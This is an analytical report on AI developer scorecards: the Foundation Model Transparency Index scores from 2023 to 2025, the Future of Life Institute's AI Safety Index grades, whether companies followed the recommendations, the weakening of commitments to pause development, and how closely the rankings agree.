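In 2023 the index team searched the web for what each developer had already published. In 2024 it kept the same standards and 100 indicators but asked companies to write reports covering every indicator (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). Companies could include information they had never released, and the team then published the reports, so a developer could gain a point simply by answering a question.

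These are the scores of the nine developers that appear in both of the last two editions:

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
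| Average of the six scored every time | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |
| Average of all developers scored | 37 (ten) | 57.9 (14) | 40.7 (13) |

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney, both added to the index in 2025, tied for last place that year with 14.

### How much of the 2024 rise came from being asked

In 2024, developers released new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which earned them 14.2 points. The rest of their score was for information that was already public when the round began:

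| | Average points |
|---|---|
| 2023 score | 37 |
| 2024 points for information already public | 43.7 |
| 2024 points for newly released information | 14.2 |
| 2024 score | 57.9 |

New answers therefore account for about two-thirds of the 21-point rise (14.2 out of 20.9).

The other 6.7 points may have little to do with greater openness. Cohere and Inflection, which averaged about 28 in 2023, declined to take part in 2024. Without them, the 2023 average would have been 39.4. The team probably also missed some published information in 2023, as it did in 2025. For the 2025 edition, an AI agent searched for information on six companies alongside the human researchers. Wan and colleagues found that the agent turned up information the humans had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. Many of the agent's finds may not have been worth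 a point. But if the team missed even four points per company in 2023, that would explain nearly all the rest of the 6.7 points.

All eight developers that were in both the 2023 and 2024 editions improved, by 19 points on average, so most of the rise would remain even if the list of companies had stayed the same. But five of the eight were scored on a different model the second time. Hugging Face had different partners as well as a different model, so its 32-point gain is hard to interpret.

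Of the other three developers, which all kept the same model, AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta six and OpenAI one. About half of AI21's 75 points came from new information. The rest, about 37 points, came from information that was already public, compared with the 25 points the team had found a few months earlier. OpenAI's only change was to explain that it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting AI-written text, which implied that it could not detect text from GPT-4.

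The new answers still included information that had not been public. Writer revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, and both Writer and AI21 published their carbon emissions from training. Across all developers, the score for computing power and its environmental effects rose from 17% to 51% of the available points. These answers are the best evidence that the FMTI increased disclosure, because the companies probably would not have filled in a 100-item report that spring if nobody had asked them to.

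Other gains were less impressive. The score for data labour, the people paid to write or label training data, rose from 17% to 50%. But three developers earned these points by saying they used no outside workers, and without those three developers the score is 36%. Developers also tended to answer the easiest questions on a topic. Twelve of the 14 described their model's risks, but only five had published adequate tests for unintended harms such as bias, and only four for deliberate misuse. Cornaggia and Cornaggia found a similar pattern at companies rated by Sustainalytics, where scores for written policies responded most. The score for outside access to training data, the most sensitive subject, fell from 20% to 7%.

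The 2024 method could also have made companies look more open than they were. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, an earlier version of the 2024 paper, that each company chose its own flagship model. The researchers could not check whether it was the company's most important one, so a company might have picked the model it was most willing to talk about. The researchers also tended to round up when an answer deserved about half a point. But a company got no points for information it had published elsewhere and left out of its report.

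### Whether the score or the questionnaire did the work

The researchers might have obtained many of the same answers by sending companies a questionnaire without publishing any scores. If the 2023 scores had put pressure on companies, the developers scored that year should have disclosed more in 2024 than those facing the index for the first time. But the eight returning developers averaged 58.3 and the six new ones averaged 57.5, which is practically no difference.

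Bommasani and colleagues took the idea for this comparison from research on face recognition software. In 2017, an audit found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies again and found that they had narrowed the gaps considerably. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been in the first audit, had gaps about as large as those it had found in the original three. This suggests that public criticism changed the companies' products, but the FMTI scores show no similar pattern.

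But the FMTI comparison is a weak test. Three of the six new developers let anyone download their model weights, compared with three of the eight returning ones, and such developers tend to score higher. All six had also agreed to take part, while five other companies the team contacted had not. The new developers could have seen the 2023 results and prepared to be scored, just as some unrated companies may have cleaned up when KLD was expanding its coverage. If so, the first edition influenced both groups, and comparing them would not reveal that influence.

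There is slightly more evidence that low scores prompt improvement. Amazon and AI21 had the lowest 2023 scores of the eight returning developers, and they then gained 29 and 50 points. Over the two years to 2025, Amazon gained 27 points and AI21 gained 41, while the two early leaders, Meta and OpenAI, lost 23 and 13. This pattern is consistent with companies mainly wanting to avoid the lowest ranks.

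Low scorers may also have gained more because they had more easy points left to collect. For example, AI21 published its first model card, a standard summary of a model's properties, during the 2024 round. Mean reversion may have contributed too, since a company would have started with an artificially low score if the team missed some of its published information in 2023. Six companies are too few to separate these explanations.

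Some developers also told the researchers that they took part because their customers had been asking for this kind of information. For those companies, the FMTI may have been a convenient format for answers they already needed to write. The index would still have been useful, but the pressure to disclose would have come from the customers.

Interviews could help settle whether the FMTI made AI developers disclose more. Bommasani and colleagues cite Kogen's 2022 study of a similar index, which ranks technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the rater's internal documents, interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Researchers could similarly ask people at AI developers who decided to answer the FMTI's questions and whether anyone senior cared about the score.

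### How much of the 2025 fall is real

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the team scored a different set of companies. The five developers that left the index had averaged about 63 in 2024. The four that joined it (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5 in 2025. Among the nine developers scored in both years, the average fell by only six points.

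The way the team gathered information also changed. Seven developers wrote their own reports in 2025. The team prepared the other six from public sources, much as it had done for everyone in 2023. The self-written reports averaged 54 points and the team's averaged 25. Anthropic and Mistral had written their own reports in 2024 but did not in 2025, so their scores are less comparable than the others:

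| Average score | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers scored | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| Anthropic and Mistral | 53.0 | 32.0 | −21.0 |

The average score barely changed among the seven companies that answered the questions themselves both times. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, but the other five lost an average of 12.

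A company that writes its own report can supply facts that no outsider could find, such as how it organizes its staff. For 59% of the indicators on what goes into a model, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any points. But companies that decline to write one may also be more secretive in general. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a report should barely affect, because they depend on something necessarily public, such as terms of use or downloadable model weights. On average, companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of the six points and the others earned 3.5. This suggests that companies that didn't write reports were less open, though by less than the overall scores imply.

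Even the reports that the team wrote depended on companies' cooperation. After seeing their initial scores in 2025, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost ten points. Anthropic did not write its own report but discussed the team's version with them at length, which may be why its score fell by only five points.

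The questions changed even more than the method. The team kept nine indicators, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Many standards became stricter. In 2024 a developer could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A few became easier. For instance, developers now had to name only their five largest sources of each type of data. They could also earn a point for energy use by saying they lacked the figure and naming the supplier that had it.

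Nobody has published scores for the 2025 reports under the 2024 rules, so the effect of the stricter test is unknown. It could easily have lowered scores by more than the six-point fall among the nine returning developers, in which case those companies became more open on average. But a harder test does not explain why their scores moved so far apart. Meta was four points behind IBM in 2024 and 64 points behind a year and a half later. The new questions would have had to suit IBM far better than Meta to produce that gap.

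### What developers stopped disclosing

The surest evidence of retreat comes from companies that stopped answering a question they had answered before. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

| Developer | Subject | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Amount of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Supplier of computing power | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
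| Meta | Chips used for training | 16,000 Nvidia A100s | The type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips |
| Mistral | Model weights | Available to download | Not available |

Stricter scoring cannot account for these changes. OpenAI's silence is particularly striking because naming a supplier of computing power is easy enough that nine of the 13 companies did it. Mistral changed how it releases its flagship model as well as what it discloses. That helps explain why its score fell so far, because developers that release their weights usually say more about how they built the model. Of the 37 points Mistral lost, 15 were on indicators about data, computing power and other inputs.

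Wan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a retreat from disclosure, and they do not report a total for the nine unchanged indicators. Nine indicators could directly explain at most nine points of any company's change, which would cover all of AI21's loss but less than a third of Meta's. Meta also withheld other information. It published a technical report on Llama 2, the model scored in 2024, but none on Llama 4, the model scored in 2025.

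AI21's record raises doubts about whether the gains from 2024 would last. The company published its carbon emissions and energy use for the first time because of the FMTI. When the FMTI team asked about its next flagship model, AI21 gave no figures and referred to its suppliers' sustainability programmes. Developers have to disclose everything again for each new model, so disclosing in one year does not commit them to disclosing in the next.

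Developers also made some progress in 2025. An earlier study had looked at 16 companies that promised the Biden administration they would protect their model weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 FMTI, eight of 13 developers described their protections, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. The two groups of companies are different, so the figures do not measure the change precisely.

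Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM reports that 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 submitted reports, but only 30% did in 2025. Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, declined in 2025, as did Apple and Nvidia. One company said it was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

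The FMTI team scored xAI and several other companies that refused to cooperate, but Microsoft, which also refused, received no score. A company that expects a bad score therefore has some chance of avoiding one by not cooperating, which weakens whatever pressure the index exerts. Companies that KLD added to its ratings could not opt out.

Some companies withheld information for reasons that a better score was unlikely to outweigh. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors copy its methods or attackers find weaknesses. Anthropic described the information behind 27 of the 100 indicators as proprietary. Whether or not these arguments are right in each case, the companies seem to have considered the questions and decided that a higher score did not justify disclosing the information.

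### Company choice or industry pressure

Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how much each company values transparency. Competition gives every developer a reason to be secretive, and lawsuits over copyrighted training data give many of them another, but their scores differ widely. IBM earned all 34 points on what goes into its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Writer earned every point on computing power, where Anthropic and OpenAI earned none.

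Some companies can disclose fully, but others may have more to lose by doing so. IBM estimated that its model cost $10 million to build, and Writer put its own at $7–8 million. Both sell to businesses, which may demand documentation before they buy. The developers whose models are believed to have used the most computing power say the least about how much they used, perhaps because they have more valuable secrets to protect. IBM and OpenAI may therefore have made different choices because they faced different incentives.

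Meta's record fits the researchers' explanation better. Its score fell by almost half, even though it still released its model's weights in 2025 and so had not become a closed developer like Mistral. A harder test and tougher competition may explain part of the drop, but Writer improved despite both.

If disclosure depends mainly on each company's own choice, the FMTI has probably helped willing companies to disclose more without putting much pressure on unwilling ones. IBM is the clearest example of a willing company. Its answers followed the format of the team's examples almost exactly, and it disclosed six things that no other developer did. Detailed questions and a public ranking give a company like this an opportunity to show its openness. Meta and OpenAI led the six long-running participants in 2023 but came last among them in 2025, despite the questions and the ranking.

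No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, so we don't yet know whether the decline in disclosure continued. Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to rise in the next edition, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use. Any such rise may be due more to the law than to the index.

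## Whether safety grades changed what AI developers do

AI developers have published more about their safety practices since the Future of Life Institute first graded them in December 2024. Evidence that the grades made any company more cautious is much harder to find. By July 2026, the institute's reviewers had concluded that four leading companies had weakened one of their most demanding promises, which was to stop work if a model became too dangerous.

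### How the institute grades companies

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), staff collected public evidence on nine companies until 3 June. They also sent each company 35 questions, many on subjects that companies rarely discuss in public, such as how they use new models internally before releasing them. Five companies answered. The seven reviewers then graded the companies in six domains:

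| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Highest grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, rewards for reporting flaws | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on outside safety tests, military use | B- (Anthropic) |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Danger thresholds, responsibility for each risk | B- (Anthropic) |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI more capable than people | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
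| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers | B (Anthropic) |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing the instructions given to models, reporting incidents | B+ (Anthropic) |

The best grade is for information sharing, the domain closest to pure disclosure, and the worst grades are for existential safety. The institute's summary correctly states that no company exceeded a C- in existential safety, but the tables in the full report show no grade above a D+. The report gives OpenAI's overall grade as C+ in one passage and C in its tables. The tables are probably right, since OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3.

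### Four editions of grades

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
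| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |
| Average of the six companies in every edition | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Number of indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Number of reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

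The average grade for the six long-running companies rose by about half a point in a year and then fell slightly. Anthropic and OpenAI made most of their gains by July 2025, before the institute published recommendations for each company.

The grading criteria also changed over the same period. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) had indicators on carbon offsets and terms of service that later editions dropped. Its indicator on military use disappeared in 2025 and returned in 2026. The letter scale has stayed the same, but the institute changed how it counts participation in its survey. In 2024 it lowered a company's transparency grade by one step for ignoring the survey, and it later made participation one indicator among several.

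Only four reviewers have served on every panel. Between the last two editions, two reviewers left and one joined. If all seven reviewers graded every domain and one was replaced by someone who graded a full letter lower, every company's score would fall by 1/7, or 0.14, even if no company had changed. The scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind actually fell by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how the scores would have moved if the reviewers had stayed the same.

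DeepSeek's scores suggest that even larger movements can reflect little change in conduct. Its score nearly tripled between July and December 2025, then fell by more than half. Throughout, it had no published safety framework and did not answer the survey. Its models changed, and in December the reviewers credited its employees with speaking more openly about risk, but it seems unlikely that the company became much more careful and then much less so within a year.

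The July 2026 edition was still the latest on the institute's website in late August. The institute aims to publish twice a year and released both earlier winter editions in December, so new grades may follow soon.

### Which recommendations companies followed

A more direct test is whether companies followed the Future of Life Institute's advice. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) introduced recommendations for each company and presented them as ways to raise future scores with "relatively modest effort". If companies felt pressure from their grades, they should have made these changes first.

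The July 2025 list had 19 recommendations for seven companies. The later editions show that by June 2026 companies had clearly met one, when Anthropic published its whistleblower policy, and had made partial progress on about six more. On the other 12, they had either not acted or left too little evidence to tell. Some of the recommendations were too vague to check, such as telling OpenAI to show "renewed commitment" to its original mission.

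Companies had less than four months to act on the earlier recommendations before the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its next edition in early November. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) then gave eight companies another 32 recommendations, some of them repeats, and six months to act on them. Meta made some progress on all four of its recommendations, but most of the other companies made little.

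Many recommendations asked companies to publish or write something:

| Recommended document | Companies advised to produce it | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Anthropic had published one. Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details |
| Safety framework | xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | xAI had published one |
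| Measurable danger thresholds | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | The institute was still asking the first three for them. xAI had not updated its framework |
| A concrete plan for controlling AI more capable than people | All | Reviewers found no credible plan |

Whistleblower policies are the best evidence that the index influenced disclosure. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index to have published its policy, and the institute told four others to match it. By November, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shared details of theirs, and Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon, which it did by the following June. A company that had never considered publishing its policy might well do so after a rater asked twice and pointed to a competitor that already had.

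But OpenAI had published its policy only after journalists revealed that it contained harsh restrictions on criticizing the company. Other companies could have learned from this that secrecy was risky, whether or not anyone graded them.

A published policy also doesn't guarantee that employees can speak freely. The 2026 reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not treat whistleblowers as well as their policies promised. They criticized Meta in particular for enforcing an agreement that barred a person from disparaging the company.

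xAI's framework is a second possible success. The institute advised xAI in July 2025 to improve its draft, and the company published a final version on 20 August. A month is enough time to revise a document in response to a grade, but xAI had been working on it already and had pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to produce one. Meta's framework is a weaker example. In December 2025 the institute listed its publication as progress, but the version then in force was dated 14 July, three days before the July edition came out.

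The institute reported in 2026 that five companies had published and updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. But according to the dates it listed, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had updated theirs since the December edition. OpenAI's framework dated from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025. xAI's grade for safety frameworks fell from D+ to D between the two editions, although its framework had not changed.

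xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not published a whistleblower policy, although writing one costs little. This counts against the view that companies will take any cheap step that raises their score. These companies may not care about the grade, or may worry that a published policy would later bind them. For the Chinese companies, another explanation is that voluntary self-governance is less common in China, where developers already face binding rules on AI, as the institute acknowledged in 2025.

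### Whether conduct changed

Other recommendations would have required companies to do something new or give up some freedom:

| Recommended change | Companies advised to make it | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More independent checks on safety testing | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Reviewers found no independent audit at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid their outside testers |
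| More thorough tests for dangerous capabilities | Meta, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek | Meta had run more. Reviewers found "gaping holes" at xAI and little to assess at the other two |
| Clearer power to act on danger | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Reviewers still could not tell who had the final say at Google DeepMind or xAI. Meta's board had no power over releases |
| Less lobbying against state AI safety laws | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Reviewers still considered both companies hostile to safety regulation at times |
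| Better results on outside safety tests | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba did better than reviewers expected. DeepSeek still did badly |

Anthropic's position on audits shows why disclosure and conduct need separate tests. The institute listed the company's commitment to third-party audits as progress, but a reviewer noted that Anthropic had no independent audit. The commitment may lead to one.

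OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to its own use of new models. It disclosed that testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The disclosure was useful, but the reviewers disliked the practice and recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before its staff begin using a model widely.

Human uplift trials, one of the more expensive safety practices, seem to have become less common. In these trials, researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without help from an AI model. The 2024 edition of the index described one by Anthropic, in which 30 people spent ten hours on questions about harmful biology, and others by Meta on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. In July 2025, Anthropic was the only company the institute credited with a trial on biological risks. A year later, the institute found that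 no company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Companies may have run trials on other models, so they may not have stopped. But they did not make the trials routine, even though the index had included them from the start.

Alibaba's results on safety tests are among the few signs of better conduct that don't depend on a company's own account. Stanford and other outside groups designed the tests, so the results are the closest thing in the index to the toxic-release figures that researchers use to study pollution. Alibaba's grade for current harms rose from D+ to C-, even though the company ignored the survey and published neither a safety framework nor a whistleblower policy, so it appeared to improve its conduct without improving its disclosure. But each edition covers newer models, which can do better on such tests simply because they follow instructions more reliably.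 One reviewer also considered passing the tests only "basic functionality".

Some companies made costly decisions that matched none of the institute's recommendations. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, because it judged an unrestricted release too dangerous. It also gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its models. The institute does not claim credit for either decision, and Anthropic had obvious reasons of its own for both.

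No safety grade has affected a release as directly as government action has. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with more safeguards, in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it.

### What lay behind Meta's rise

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in July 2026, but it would have done so even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai, which had been ahead of it, both fell below 1.0. Meta's score rose only from 1.10 to 1.32, so the index's clearest apparent success reflects a small improvement.

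Its domain grades show where the improvement came from:

| Meta's grades | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ |

Meta's grade rose most in information sharing, after it answered the survey for the first time. It also published a fuller framework in April 2026 and ran more tests, so its progress did not come only from answering the survey. Its grade fell for current harms, where reviewers rely most on outside tests and reported incidents. They cited incidents involving sexual chatbots and a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety. The institute had also just added an indicator on serious incidents, so this grade could have fallen even if Meta's conduct had stayed the same.

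In December the institute had advised Meta, among other things, to answer the survey, improve its tests and take extreme risks more seriously. Meta partly followed all three recommendations, as one would expect if the index had influenced it. But the reviewers linked Meta's change of attitude to a reshuffle of its leadership. The new leaders could have made the same changes without reading the report, or used its recommendations as a convenient list of things to fix.

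### The retreat from promises to pause

Pausing development is the commitment in a safety framework most likely to cost a company money. At the Seoul summit in 2024, all six companies in the first edition of the index pledged to write frameworks that said when they would pause development because they could not manage a risk. Three had published frameworks by that December, and the reviewers complained that none was specific enough about when the company would pause.

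Companies then moved in the other direction, according to the 2026 edition:

| Company | Date of latest framework | Change the institute reported | Grade for safety frameworks, December 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Replaced a commitment to pause alone with one to consider pausing, depending on competitors | C+ to B- |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors | C+ to C+ |
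| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Effectively dropped its earlier commitments to pause | C+ to C |
| Meta | April 2026 | Weakened its commitments to pause | D+ to C- |

Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the institute has asked the company to reverse it. The grading sheets describe the later version 3.2, which separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own commitments are less ambitious, such as keeping or improving its existing protections against helping people make known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

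Calling OpenAI's framework a retreat oversimplifies it. The company may adjust its safeguards in light of risks from other developers' models, but only if this doesn't increase the overall risk of severe harm, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than its competitors'. The framework still includes halting development among the measures for its highest level of danger. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, says on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is "demonstrably unsafe", which goes further than these terms support.

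The OpenAI change is also more than a year old. The framework was already in force in July 2025, when reviewers graded the company and the institute praised its approach to managing risk as more robust. The 2026 criticism therefore reflects closer attention to an old clause as well as new decisions by other companies. The institute gives less detail on Google DeepMind and Meta, so it is harder to judge how much those two gave up.

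Competition appears to be the main reason for the change. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But they wanted a pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms others could verify. If a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the danger may be no smaller.

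The reviewers think that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom. Suppose five developers each promise to pause if the other four do the same. If one refuses, the other four are free to continue, though they would have stopped had their promises been unconditional. The companies' argument is stronger the sooner the fifth developer is likely to catch up. Either way, a conditional promise is of little use until somebody defines the conditions, and the companies had not settled what would trigger a joint pause, what would end it or who would decide.

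The grades did little to discourage this retreat. The same edition that criticized Anthropic and Meta for weakening their promises gave them higher marks for their safety frameworks. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's decision had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But Anthropic's framework was the most detailed in the index, with clearer definitions and a named officer responsible for it, and this apparently outweighed the loss of the pledge. A manager comparing the two editions could reasonably conclude that writing a longer framework would raise a company's grade more than keeping a strict promise.

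Public criticism may have put more pressure on the companies than the grades did. Axios's report on the July edition focused mainly on the weakened pledges. The institute stopped collecting evidence in June, so the grades don't reflect whether any company later restored its pledge or held back a model.

### How companies answered their grades

When the first edition appeared, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not respond to Time's requests for comment. A year later, some replied in general terms, without promising to change any particular practice. OpenAI told The Independent that it was working with independent experts on strong safeguards and rigorous tests. Google pointed to its safety framework, which the reviewers criticized for having thresholds that were hard to measure and unclear lines of authority. The American Bazaar reported that xAI sent what appeared to be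 an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies".

Mistral responded more fully to its F in 2026, telling Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights, because customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that open models prevent a few companies from deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone.

Mistral has a point about the reviewers' preferences, since they criticized Meta in 2024 for releasing its weights and later advised it to be more cautious. A company whose business depends on open weights will not follow that advice just to get a better grade. But Mistral could follow the institute's first recommendation to it, publishing a safety framework, and still release its weights.

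Max Tegmark, the institute's president, believes the index is working. He told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He also gave Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of improvement (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). He speaks to people at these companies and may know of discussions that outsiders can't see, but he has an interest in the index's success and did not describe a decision it had changed.

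His other evidence is that more companies answer the survey. Two of six gave substantial answers in 2024, three of seven in July 2025, five of eight that December and five of nine in 2026. The institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), overstated the December increase by saying that five companies had taken part for the first time. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new. xAI and Z.ai had answered in 2024, and OpenAI had joined them in July 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

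The increase still suggests that companies began to take the rater more seriously. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had previously only referred the institute to public documents, but in December they gave it unpublished details about whistleblowing. xAI, however, answered the first three surveys but ignored the fourth, and it received its first failing grade in that round.

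## Whether AI scorecards agree and how a developer could raise its grade cheaply

A company with several ESG ratings can advertise the best one, but AI developers have less opportunity to do this. The FMTI and the AI Safety Index rank the same three large developers above the other companies that both cover, although they rank the rest quite differently.

### How closely the rankings match

Eight developers appear in both the December 2025 FMTI and the July 2026 AI Safety Index:

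| Developer | FMTI score | FMTI rank | AI Safety Index score | AI Safety Index rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | 9 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | 4 |

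Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match, from −1 (exact opposites) to 1 (identical). For n companies, where d is the difference between a company's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.79

This looks better than the average correlation of 0.54 between ESG raters, but that figure came from 924 companies. With only eight developers, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.96, so the true agreement could be slight or almost complete. The result also depends on which edition of the AI Safety Index is used. The December 2025 edition is closer in time to the FMTI but leaves out Mistral. For the other seven developers, the correlation is 0.71, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

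The scorecards agree mostly about the top three developers. If the other five are ranked on their own, the squared differences in rank add up to 16, which gives a correlation of 1 − (6 × 16) / (5 × 24) = 0.2.

The two raters also assess some of the same things, such as risk thresholds, outside testing and whistleblower protection. A secretive company loses marks with both. Part of the 0.79 may therefore come from both raters measuring openness, which would make the FMTI a poor check on the safety grades.

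Other scorecards are narrower. The non-profit SaferAI rates how developers manage risk, which overlaps mainly with two of the AI Safety Index's six domains, risk assessment and safety frameworks. A UC Berkeley assessment in April 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta followed a list of high-priority practices to varying degrees, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Comparing rankings of so few companies proves very little. Four companies can be ranked in 24 different orders, so two raters who ranked them at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of agreeing perfectly.

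### Why the rankings differ

DeepSeek alone accounts for half of the total squared difference. It releases its model weights, and developers that do this tend to score higher on the FMTI. Stanford CRFM lists six developers, including Google and OpenAI, that earned no points for basic information about the model itself, and DeepSeek is not among them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers marked DeepSeek down for having no safety framework and for poor results on safety tests. The scorecards differ here in scope, because the FMTI does not assess whether a model is safe, and the institute's reviewers give little attention to training data or water use, which earn points on the FMTI.

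The choice of companies differs as well. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs lead the FMTI, but the institute has never graded them.

The raters apply different tests to some of the same subjects. The FMTI scores whether a developer has disclosed its risk thresholds. The institute's reviewers also consider whether the thresholds are measurable and whether crossing one would stop a release. A developer can earn an FMTI point by describing its protection for whistleblowers, while the reviewers consider how it has treated them. A company with a good whistleblower policy but a bad record could therefore do well on the FMTI and badly with the reviewers.

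The weights are harder to compare. Each FMTI indicator is worth one point, so the 34 on data, computing power and other inputs make up 34% of the score. In the AI Safety Index, each domain counts for a sixth of the grade, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighted the indicators in a domain equally, one of the four on existential safety would be worth about 4.2% of the overall grade, and one of the ten on information sharing about 1.7%. But each reviewer chooses their own weights, and nobody could estimate them from the published scores, because there are 37 indicators and only nine companies. Researchers calculated what percentage of the disagreement between ESG ratings came from scope, measurement and weight, but that calculation is impossible for these scorecards.

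Scorecards can legitimately disagree to some extent when one measures transparency and another measures safety. A developer that openly described reckless practices would deserve a high transparency score and a low safety grade. OpenAI provided a mild example when it admitted that outside testers finished testing a new model only after its own staff had begun using the model widely.

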